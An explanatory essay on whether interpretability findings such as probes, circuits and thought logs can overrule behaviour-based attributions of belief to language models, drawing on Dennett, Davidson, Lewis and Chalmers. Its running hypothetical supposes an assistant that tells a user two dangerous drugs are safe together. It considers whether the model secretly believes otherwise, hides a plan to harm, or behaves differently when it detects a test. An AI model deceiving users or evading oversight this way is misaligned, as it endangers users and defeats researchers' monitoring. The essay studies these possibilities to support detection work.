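# Can Interpretability Evidence Overrule Behavioral Interpretation of What an AI Believes?

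## Interpreting a system's beliefs and looking inside it

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People often describe these systems as believing things, such as that Paris is in France or that a file has gone missing. Philosophers of mind ask whether such descriptions are literally true and what would make them true. They argued about the beliefs of people, animals and imaginary aliens long before there were chatbots, and most of their evidence was behavior. With language models, researchers in the field of interpretability can also inspect every number a model computes while producing an answer, and some of them try to tell from those numbers what the model takes to be true.

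Behavioral and interpretability evidence can conflict. In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant model whether two drugs are safe to take together. The model says they are and draws up a medication schedule with both tablets at breakfast. A researcher also runs a probe, a small separate program that classifies statements as true or false using only the model's internal numbers. The probe classifies "these drugs are safe together" as false. What does the model believe about the drugs?

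When a probe's reading conflicts with what a model tells a user, the model may be mistaken, with the probe picking up something other than belief. The model may also be lying, or it may have no settled belief. Safety researchers need to know which of these is true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can label an example as strategic deception without making claims about the model's beliefs and goals. They think such claims are difficult at best, and that for current models there may be no determinate answer.

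### Belief, and two theories of it

Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Other attitudes can have the same content. One person believes that the drugs are safe together, another hopes so, and a third doubts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), belief is distinctive partly because it is supposed to fit the world. If the drugs turn out to be dangerous, the person who believed they were safe was mistaken, unlike someone who merely wanted them to be safe.

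Belief also guides action, so someone who thinks two drugs are safe together will take them together. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) build their account on both features: a state must track the truth and guide action to count as a belief. A leaflet can carry the information that two drugs interact badly without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly grants that a model can answer a question about the capital of France because its internal states contain the relevant information, but denies that this alone makes any of those states a belief.

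Interpretationism is the view that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, by an interpretation that makes best sense of the system. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. If Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls, the belief that a hurricane may be coming ties all of this together, and on Dennett's view there is nothing more to her having the belief than her fitting such a pattern. The pattern includes her dispositions, meaning what she would do in a given circumstance whether or not it ever arises. (Salt has the disposition to dissolve in water even while it sits in the shaker.)

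Goldstein and Levinstein stress in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this view, beliefs and desires must be attributed together. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom believing something is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. The breakfast schedule makes equally good sense whether the model aims to help the user and believes the drugs are safe together, or aims to harm the user and believes they are not. The schedule alone can't settle which interpretation is right, so an interpreter has to look at what the model does, or would do, in other situations.

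Representationalism, defended by Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske among others, is the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that has that content and plays the role of belief in the system. On this view, the model believes that the drugs are safe together only if something inside it represents them as safe and affects its reasoning, replies and plans in the way beliefs do. Philosophers sometimes use the metaphor of having the representation in one's "belief box". The role still has to be spelled out for language models, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

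Interpreters also need some rule for choosing among interpretations that fit the behavior. Under the principle of charity, a good interpretation makes its subject largely right, or largely reasonable, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson's version favors interpretations on which the subject's beliefs are true, so if the drugs are in fact dangerous, that counts somewhat against saying that the model believes they are safe. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, preferred a version that allows for the subject's history, so that the interpreter ascribes the errors anyone might have made with the same evidence and training. On this version, a model that learned its pharmacology from an out-of-date manual could count as believing something false without being any less reasonable.

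### From text to activations, and what researchers do with them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. At this stage the list for "safe" is the same whether the sentence is about drugs or a bank robbery. The lists then pass through many layers in sequence. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "safe" comes to reflect that the sentence is about drugs. A small neural network then transforms each list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

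Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes a particular input. They differ from the network's weights, which are settings that change during training and then stay the same from one conversation to the next. When researchers talk about looking inside a model to see what it believes about a statement, they usually mean examining its activations while it processes that statement.

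A probe takes some of these activations, such as the list for the last token at one middle layer, and outputs a prediction, such as "true", "false" or a probability in between. Researchers train it on activations from statements whose truth they already know, and it never receives the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are considering. Probes work well for some properties. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. Probes on the model's activations predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

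The simplest way to probe for truth is to look for a direction in a model's activations. Suppose the activations for each statement were just two numbers instead of many thousands, so that each statement was a point on graph paper. The points below are made up.

| Statement | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Paris is in Italy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
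| Aspirin is a drug | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Aspirin is a metal | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| These drugs are safe together | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The sum of the two numbers sorts the first four statements, though neither number does so alone. The first number is 5 and 2 for the true statements and 3 and 0 for the false ones, so no cut-off separates them, and the second number has the same problem. But every true statement has a sum of 8 and every false one a sum of 4, so a probe could draw its line at 6. On the graph paper, going from false to true means moving up and to the right by equal amounts. This is the truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Moving down and to the right changes the subject from medicine to geography without changing the sum. The statement about the two drugs has a sum of 4, so it falls on the false side.

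A real plot is much messier. Herrmann and Levinstein also warn that a clean separation like the one in their two-dimensional sketch might reflect some other property that happens to correlate with truth in the statements the researchers chose.

Another worry is that a probe might compute the information itself instead of finding it in the model. In the Othello case, the activations might contain only a record of the moves so far, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the board from that record. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, therefore distinguish between information that a model's activations carry and information that the model uses. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output changes as it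 should. When researchers flipped a square in the Othello model's activations, the model's next moves shifted to fit the altered board.

In the sketch, an intervention on the drug statement would add 2 to both numbers and move the point from (1, 3) to (3, 5), where the sum is 8. This would reveal little, because the model already calls the drugs safe and we would expect the same reply whether or not it uses the truth direction. A better test would use another pair of drugs that the model correctly warns against and whose statement of safety also falls on the false side. If moving that point to the true side removes the warning, the direction has some influence on the model's replies about drugs. The test would not show whether the direction had any influence on the breakfast schedule.

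Circuits are meant to fill that kind of gap. A circuit is a traced set of internal components and connections that together produce a given behavior. Tracing one follows the chain from input to output, whereas intervening on one direction tests a single link. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in which researchers found that it answered factual questions by combining separately stored facts and selected rhyming words before writing the lines that led up to them. A circuit for the drug case might run from the two drug names to a shared side effect, then to the reply. It might also show that the state the probe detects has no path to the schedule.

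### Evidence about belief, and what belief consists in

Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for looking inside a language model is that the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on it. To find out whether a person thinks one thing is more likely than another, an economist can offer them a choice between a dollar bet on each and see which they take. A language model can't collect the dollar, and it might not care about the money if it could. But researchers can see and edit all of its activations, and it starts each new conversation from the same state.

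Part of this argument is now out of date. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein could describe the behavior of language models as very limited, with no long-term planning. Goldstein and Levinstein later pointed to coding agents that break a goal into steps, write and test software across many files, and revise their plans when something fails. These agents give an interpreter much more behavior to work with. Still, an interpreter has only ever seen a small part of what a model would do, which raises the evidential question of whether internal findings can correct a conclusion drawn from the behavior observed so far.

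This question is easy to confuse with the constitutive question of whether internal facts could make a difference to belief even if every behavioral disposition stayed the same. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. He wanted to know "how do the facts determine these facts?" and was clear that he was not describing a real-life investigation. The constitutive question is Lewis's question applied to internal facts.

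The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that shows why it is appealing to think interpretability evidence cannot overrule behavioral interpretation. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction, steps out of a spacecraft and settles into American life as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic activist. His dispositions are perfectly normal by human standards. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even though we know almost nothing about what is in his head. Someone who thinks that belief requires the right internal representations has to withhold judgment until more is known about what is in there.

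In the drug example, the observed behavior so far consists of one reply and one schedule, and the obvious interpretation is that the model believes the drugs are safe together. The probe's reading makes the researcher suspicious enough to try other prompts. The model warns against the combination when a pharmacist asks about it, and marks the pair as dangerous when a hospital asks for a table of interactions. The obvious interpretation was too hasty, and an internal finding gave the first reason to doubt it, so the answer to the evidential question is yes. But everything the probe helped to uncover was a fact about how the model would behave. Similarly, an X-ray can show that a glass is fragile even if it has survived every knock so far, although being fragile is only a matter of how the glass would break.

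The constitutive question requires a different case, in which two assistant models give the same output to every possible prompt. Both tell users, pharmacists and hospitals that the drugs are safe. In one model, the statement about the drugs falls on the true side of the truth direction. In the other, it falls on the false side, but later layers compensate for the difference. Do the two models believe different things? The probe can't be justified here by its ability to predict untested behavior, because the models don't differ in behavior. Someone who trusted the probe completely in the original case can therefore consistently answer no.

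(The dispositions that stay the same here are responses to inputs. A researcher who edits activations has altered the model itself, and two models that match on every prompt might well come apart under the same edit.)

These questions lead to three views of how internal findings bear on what a system believes. On the behavioral view, a system's dispositions settle what it believes, and looking inside can reveal nothing about its beliefs that those dispositions do not already settle. On the evidential view, internal findings are further evidence about which interpretation is best. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* says that Lewis's interpreter may draw on any fact about Karl that is not already a fact about his mind or his meanings, so that interpreter could use internal findings as evidence. On the representationalist view, a belief is an internal representation that plays the right role,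 so a researcher with good enough tools could find the belief itself.

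## The view that behavior settles what a system believes

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), published a year before Lewis's paper of the same name, Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of the speaker's mind. The interpreter begins by noting which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances. A German speaker, for example, accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and rejects it when the sky is clear. But people accept a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so this evidence alone doesn't settle either one. "Es regnet" could mean that it is snowing, if the speaker always mistakes rain for snow. The principle of charity counts against this reading, because the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about things in plain view and works out the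 meanings from there.

One sentence is weak evidence, but the interpreter has to make sense of all the speaker's sentences together. Davidson thought a theory of truth for a language could explain how the meanings of its sentences depend on the meanings of its words, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. An interpreter who gets "regnet" wrong will therefore have trouble with every sentence that contains it. But Davidson also thought that more than one theory could fit everything a speaker says and does, and that there would then be no further fact about which was correct. He compared this to recording a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

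Goldstein and Levinstein quote Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire, each of which relies on the other. Wanting something, for example, is a disposition to do what would usually achieve it if one's beliefs were true. Nobody can apply either definition alone, but we can narrow down an agent's beliefs and desires together by observing more of its actions. One action fits many pairs of beliefs and desires, and further actions rule most of them out. In the same way, x + y = 10 leaves x open, but adding x − y = 4 means x must be 7. Neither definition refers to anything inside the agent.

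### Belief as whatever predicts behavior

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) says there is an objective fact about what you believe, but he thinks we can confirm it only by seeing how well a certain way of predicting your behavior works. Many people find it obvious instead that beliefs must be in the head. Dennett imagines someone arguing that you either believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't, that this must come down to the state of your brain, and that a good enough science of the brain could therefore "trump" any method that relies on behavior. On this view, having a belief is like having a virus. Researchers who trust a probe over a model's answers reason in much the same way.

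He calls this method the intentional strategy. You treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given what it has been exposed to and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. In one of his examples, Mrs. Gardner answers the phone and agrees that the caller will come home within the hour, bring the boss to dinner and pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. Martians who could track every particle would reach the same prediction only by calculating each turn and near-collision along the way. They would also miss a pattern if they never noticed that the car's route makes little difference.

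Dennett denies that this generous view gives everything beliefs. The lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there, but attributing that belief to it adds no predictive power because everyone already knew it would stay put. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) propose three tests in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* A good explanation in terms of beliefs must make accurate predictions, make them in a wide range of circumstances, and make them easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its "desire" to fall fails because we can't specify independently when the apple has that desire. But if you tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, you can easily predict that it will describe Lu as reading French and holding office hours. Deriving the same prediction from the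 model's training data and weights would be hopeless in practice.

Predictions of this kind sometimes fail, since nobody is perfectly rational. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses pictures made of dots to explain how a pattern can be real despite its exceptions. Each picture has 900 dots, printed as ten black, ten white and so on to form five black bars, with random errors added. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of the errors takes fewer, unless the list is so long that it cancels the saving. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description. He thinks beliefs are patterns in behavior, so a model that warns a hundred users against combining two drugs and tells one that the combination is safe can still believe that it is dangerous.

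On this view, a system's internal states also matter, but only after we have interpreted its behavior. A simple thermostat has a state that we might call the belief that the room is too cold. If we connected the same device to a water tank, that state would be about the water level. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes the thermostat's states harder to reinterpret as being about something else, and requires more complicated machinery. So a system with rich, predictable behavior must have complex internal machinery. But we first find that describing the system as a believer works, and then look for internal states that could explain why, rather than finding representations first and inferring beliefs from them. An internal state counts as a representation because of its part in regulating the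 system's behavior.

It follows that a probe can't discover a hidden belief by finding a state that has no influence on anything the model would ever do. Influencing a single answer isn't enough to make a state a belief either. In an earlier essay, *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), Dennett imagines a surgeon who writes "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of Tom, an only child. When a friend asks whether he has any siblings, Tom mentions the brother. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may realize that he has been talking nonsense, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Either way, the surgeon hasn't given him the belief, because it doesn't fit with the rest of what Tom thinks and says. Similarly, an intervention wouldn't give a model a new belief if it changed the model's answer about whether two drugs are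 safe together but not its answers about their side effects and doses.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that better interpretability should not undermine the interpretationist case for beliefs in language models, just as better neuroscience does not undermine it for people. A full account of a model's circuits would be far too unwieldy to replace "it believes that Lu teaches French history". This is a good reply to the claim that knowing the mechanism would show there are no beliefs. It is much less help when the dispute is about which belief a model has, because "it believes the drugs are dangerous" is as easy to work with as "it believes the drugs are safe".

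### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this view into an experiment. They ask whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, predicts its other answers about the same case. The number, z, lies between 0 and 1 and stands for how strongly the model believes something, such as that a patient has chronic kidney disease. It is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly. For each yes-or-no decision j, such as whether to screen the patient, they assume that

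logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model's answer is yes, and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β separately for each decision. A higher α makes a yes more likely, and a higher β makes the model's decision depend more sharply on its belief. Yes and no are equally likely when logit(z) equals −α/β. With made-up values of 2 for β and about 4.4 for α, this happens when z is 10%. The model would then recommend screening about 84% of the time if z were 20%, and about 18% if z were 5%.

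Requiring β to be positive means that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without some such restriction, the exercise would be uninformative, because a single number can encode any behavior if the code is complicated enough. Wilder makes the same point in an essay of his own, where he says that any behavior looks rational if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to the agent. He thinks we can't avoid relying on some standard for how a rational agent's beliefs and choices should fit together.

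The cases come from three domains, with 500 cases in each. The first is patients from a US health survey who may have kidney disease. The second is transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The third is social science experiments, where the model has to predict which of two conditions produced the higher average result. Nine models answered 16 separate prompts about each case, three asking how likely something is and thirteen asking for a decision. Most of the decision prompts present the same choice in different ways. For example, the model might be told to screen anyone with at least a 33.3% chance of disease, offered a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, or told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who only maximized expected value would treat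 all three alike.

For cases held back from the fitting, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for less capable ones. Neither a second latent number nor more flexible curves detectably improved the results. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate on a domain and a style of question left out of the fitting.

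A single question was often nearly as predictive as the whole set. For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is good evidence that the probabilities such a model states about a patient are closely connected to the decisions it would make about that patient. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted less well. Those models also often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

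It is less clear what exactly has the belief. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and because the software picks each token partly at random, two runs on the same patient can reason differently. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and then sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers from one run usually helped predict answers from another, but answers that followed the same reasoning were generally better predictors. So the model as a whole may have a rough opinion about the patient, while each run has a more definite one. A researcher who compares a probe's reading in one run with a decision in another could easily mistake a difference between runs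 for a conflict between the model's internal state and its behavior.

Smolin and Wilder compute z entirely from outputs, and they leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. The activations might contain one quantity that all sixteen answers depend on, or several unconnected processes that produce compatible answers. The results would also look the same if a model represented one probability internally but consistently answered according to a different one. Nothing in these tasks gave a model an obvious reason to do that, so high concordance here is weak evidence about how well z would work for a model that was trying to deceive.

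### Behavior first, mechanisms second

Smolin and Wilder suggest that their method could help interpretability researchers by identifying precisely what behavior they need to explain. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, build a research program on a similar idea. They take it from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues complained in 2017 that their field had come to focus on neural circuits at the expense of what animals do. Someone who had studied only an ostrich feather would never guess that flight exists. It makes more sense to notice first that birds fly, then that they do it by flapping their wings, and only then to ask what feathers contribute.

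The parallel is clearer with weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field so that they don't jam each other. Researchers studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish catching prey, they realized that signals covering the whole body were mostly communication from other fish, and that signals from prey covered a much smaller area. They then tried more localized signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that their earlier experiments had missed.

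Friedman and Duede treat conversation as a language model's natural environment and propose to vary four parts of it: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the issue, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Asking each model once at the start would not have revealed this. In the drug example, researchers could similarly let the model read several patients' records and order their medicines, then check whether it ever orders the two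 drugs together.

This program is compatible with the behavioral view but doesn't establish it. Friedman and Duede largely set aside whether models have beliefs, and object mainly that current probes can't distinguish belief from similar states such as acceptance. In the fish research, behavior helped researchers decide where to look, but the filter they found was still inside the fish. Friedman and Duede also admit that a result in one context may not hold in another, and think such slow progress is appropriate for a powerful technology. But we attribute beliefs largely because we expect them to carry over from one situation to the next. If a model's behavior doesn't carry over, we have some reason to doubt that it has a settled belief at all.

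### Whether there is enough behavior to interpret

In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought that models did too little for any of this to work. They pointed to the absence of long-term planning and doubted that models had clear preferences, which decision theorists use to reconstruct a person's beliefs. They also considered paying for honest forecasts. Under a rule based on the Brier score, announcing a probability x earns 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A person who thinks that rain is 70% likely can expect to earn 79 cents by announcing 70%, but only 70 cents by announcing 100%. People can therefore expect to earn the most by forecasting honestly, but the scheme fails with models for the same reason as the dollar bets.

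Smolin and Wilder's experiment seems to weaken this part of the argument. Their models couldn't spend the points, but following the prompt was enough for the strongest ones to accept and decline bets at close to the odds that their stated probabilities implied. An agent's goals come from its user, which Goldstein and Levinstein see as a complication. This can also make the agent's beliefs easier to identify, because knowing the goal removes one of Stalnaker's two unknowns. If someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug and it rewrites one file, the agent presumably believes that the fault is in that file. The inference fails if the agent also has a goal that nobody gave it, which is the possibility that safety researchers worry about most.

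The claim about planning is obsolete now that agents carry out long tasks, but Goldstein and Levinstein have other reservations about these agents. Many start every session with no memory of the last, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs. Their behavior may also reflect a mix of tendencies from different stages of training, and small changes in wording can alter it. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. One of their replies is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs, which fits the finding that a model's estimates depend on the reasoning that precedes them. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that some of its inconsistent answers are lies. If Smolin and Wilder's results on framing are typical, the instability is also smaller in more capable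 models.

The lack of memory also has an advantage. A person asked about the same patient in sixteen different ways would soon start trying to be consistent with their earlier answers, which a model that starts afresh each time can't do. Herrmann and Levinstein list the ability to reset a model among the advantages of studying its mind, and it is just as useful to a researcher who never looks inside. So the 2024 argument no longer works as a general claim that models don't do enough, but it still applies to models that may behave differently when they detect a test. Such a model may do any amount of ordinary work without ever showing the behavior that would expose it.

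### Rival interpretations of the same behavior

The main objection to the behavioral view is that any finite record of behavior fits more than one interpretation. The breakfast schedule, for example, fits both a helpful model that is mistaken about the drugs and a harmful one that isn't. A longer record doesn't remove the problem, because an interpreter can account for any new behavior by adding another desire. If the model also tells pharmacists and hospitals that the drugs are safe, it may believe this, or it may want to deceive them too.

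Interpretationists can reply that rival interpretations usually predict different behavior in some situation. Suppose a user asks the model to choose between the original pair of drugs and another pair that it would have to recognize as deadly. A model that wants to harm the user has a reason to recommend the deadly pair, while one that is merely wrong about the original pair doesn't. If the model doesn't recommend the deadly pair, we can still say that it wants to harm the user by adding that it is afraid of being caught, but then it should behave differently when it thinks that nobody will check. As in the case of the dots, each exception makes the description longer, until eventually it is no better than a list of everything the model has done.

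Defenders of the behavioral view can also point out that, on their view, what a system believes depends on all its dispositions, not just on what it has done so far. Two interpretations may both fit the model's past behavior but imply different predictions about what it would do if a hospital put it in charge of prescriptions. There would still be a fact about which is right, even if we didn't know it.

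Two interpretations may occasionally remain tied even when we consider all of a system's dispositions. Dennett accepts that two could be about equally good and better than any other, and that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what someone believes, as when people deceive themselves. He thinks people are connected to the world in so many ways that ties between radically different interpretations of them are unlikely enough to ignore in practice. Language models have fewer such connections than we do but many more than a thermostat. If Smith and colleagues are right that there may be no determinate answer about what current models believe, an interpretationist can accept this without thinking that anyone has overlooked something.

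The appeal to dispositions answers the objection, but it also means that testing cannot fully settle what a system believes, because nobody can try every prompt. A researcher who accepts the behavioral view can therefore still use a probe to choose which prompts to try next. However, the researcher has to say that two systems with the same dispositions have the same beliefs, even if one of them is Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that finds all its replies in a stored list.

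## The view that internal findings are further evidence for the best interpretation

Some interpretationists deny that Blockhead believes what we believe, and they can do so because their interpreter can use more than behavior. The physical facts Lewis gives his interpreter include the mass and charge of each particle in Karl, Karl's physical history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. For a language model, the equivalent data would include its weights, its training and its activations on every possible prompt. Lewis's statement of the problem doesn't exclude activations or a probe's reading of them.

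On Lewis's view, the interpreter can use a neuroscientist's findings about what is going on in Karl's head. When Lewis says that "esoteric scientific findings" must be kept out to avoid changing the subject, he is talking about the principles that define belief. He thinks these must be platitudes of common sense, such as that people generally do what they think will get them what they want.

How the interpreter should use that information is less clear. Lewis lists six principles, including charity and a requirement that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements. Most of the others concern language. None of the six requires a belief to correspond to anything in the brain, so an interpreter could follow them all and use a complete brain scan only to predict what Karl would do next.

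Another of the six principles clearly leaves room for evidence from a probe, though. It holds that what Karl could be made to say should normally match what he believes, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. So before we infer the model's belief about the two drugs from its reply, we have to judge whether it has a reason to deceive the user, and the reply is poor evidence about that.

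### Interpreting inner states as well as behavior

Nine years later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) gave internal states a larger role. He describes a mass-produced calculator in which a hardware state, S, stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. S counts as storing that number because of what it normally causes. In one defective calculator, S lacks its usual effects. If we looked only at this calculator, we would have no reason to say that S stores the number. Lewis thinks it still does, because that is what S does in calculators of this kind.

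He says the same about people. The best interpretation is a scheme that assigns beliefs and desires to physical states, and it has to work well for Karl's whole kind, including Karl at other times and in other circumstances. Karl might therefore believe that he is a fool even if we would never say so from studying him alone.

Suppose that, across millions of conversations, one internal state of the assistant model accompanies warnings and correct answers about dangerous drug combinations. If the model is in that state while it draws up the breakfast schedule, Lewis's scheme implies that it believes the combination is dangerous. One exception doesn't change what the state means, but exceptions have to stay rare. If further training changed what the state does in most conversations, the state would have a different meaning under the scheme.

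In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, an outline of his book of the same name, Williams (2021) summarizes a theory in which the interpreter interprets inner states. He starts with simpler cases, such as the metal strip in a thermostat, which represents the temperature of the room because its function is to bend by a certain amount at a certain temperature. He thinks perceptions represent things in roughly the same way. Beliefs need a different account because they can be false without anything in the person's head having malfunctioned. For example, someone may have good evidence that a garden wall will be standing tomorrow, and the wall may still fall down. So Williams considers the internal states that lead from perception to action and asks which interpretation of them would make the person most rational.

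Pautz (2021) illustrates this view with Sally, an early human without language who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Two inner states lead from her perception to her hand movement, one working like a belief and the other like a desire. The better interpretation is that she believes there is a tomato in front of her and wants to eat it. Believing that there is mud in front of her and wanting to eat mud would also explain why she reached out, but it would be irrational for her to believe that while looking at a tomato. We still choose between interpretations by how rational they make her, as Davidson and Dennett do, but we are now interpreting her inner states as well as her movements.

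### Chalmers's thought log

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes turning Lewis's imaginary task into a research program. The task is unrealistic for people largely because nobody knows enough about their brains. Researchers can come much closer to knowing all the computational facts about an AI system, and Chalmers wants them to use those facts, together with relevant facts about its environment, to work out its beliefs and goals.

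He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. A system whose activations represent "kill" and "humans" could be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because an internal state with the content "these drugs are safe together" might be something the system believes or only something it is supposing while it plans.

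Chalmers therefore proposes a thought log, which would record each proposition and the system's attitude to it. In his chess example, the log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Ideally, the log would also show which thoughts led to which others and what mechanism produced each thought. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and infinitely many similar propositions. Chalmers suggests recording only the most significant attitudes, or only those that are active at the time.

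The restriction to active attitudes limits what a probe can show. You believe that Paris is the capital of France even when you are asleep, and Chalmers thinks a network would store such standing beliefs in its weights. Activations contain only what the model is judging at that moment. If a probe finds no sign that the model is judging the drugs to be dangerous while it writes the schedule, the model may still have a standing belief that they are dangerous but not be using it.

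Chalmers reviews four existing methods, including causal tracing. Researchers scramble the model activations that correspond to "the Eiffel Tower", so that the model stops answering "Paris", and then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see which restorations bring the answer back. They can then edit the layer that mattered most, so that the model gives Rome as the tower's location and even recommends flying there to see it. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so it's doubtful that the model has acquired a belief.

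To train a probe, researchers must choose each proposition in advance and know whether it is true in the training examples. Feng and colleagues partly avoided the first requirement by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could decode propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose anything in advance. They are small networks that redescribe a model's activations using a few features from a very large set. One autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about a hundred were active at a time. Just under half seemed to have a recognizable meaning, as judged by Claude. These features are mostly concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and Chalmers thinks getting from concepts to whole propositions will take much more work.

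The fourth method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The reasoning already consists of propositions in plain language, and sometimes contains goals and probabilities. However, it often includes false reasons for the answer and omits important ones.

Probes measure what information a model's activations carry, while causal tracing tests how the model uses those activations. Chalmers doubts that either information or use alone can settle what an internal state represents, and he finds the Othello experiment more convincing than an ordinary probe because it tested both. Like Stalnaker, he ties belief and desire to action. So if the entries in a thought log didn't help explain what the system did, we would have reason to reject the log, however well it matched the activations.

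### Two ways for a finding to count

An internal finding may help an interpreter predict behavior that nobody has seen yet. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, explain why this could matter for safety. A single dangerous action may be a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, but evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would give us more reason to expect further attempts. Someone who holds the behavioral view can accept all of this. The software engineer Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, even says that a pattern of activations exists only insofar as it is useful for prediction.

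The finding may instead be part of what an interpretation has to make sense of, like Sally's two inner states. It would then count as evidence even if it predicted nothing new. Imagine researchers who already know what the assistant model would do in every possible conversation, so a probe can't tell them more about its behavior. On Williams's view, they still have to work out how to interpret its internal states. If those states lead from the names of the drugs to a dangerous side effect, then to the user's likely reaction, and only then to the reassuring reply, it is natural to interpret some of them as a belief that the drugs are dangerous and a plan to hide it. If nothing like this happens inside the model, that interpretation has less support.

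The two possibilities have different consequences only when we know all of a system's dispositions. In practice we never do, and whichever possibility is right, we have to decide how far a probe's reading should change our minds.

### The drug example in numbers

Suppose that the model's behavior so far makes the odds 9 to 1 that it believes what it says about the drugs. In other words, we are 90% confident that it does. The probe then reads "false". Suppose also that the probe reads "false" with probability 0.9 if the model disbelieves the claim, and with probability 0.05 if it believes it. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the old odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

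9/1 × 0.05/0.9 = 1/2

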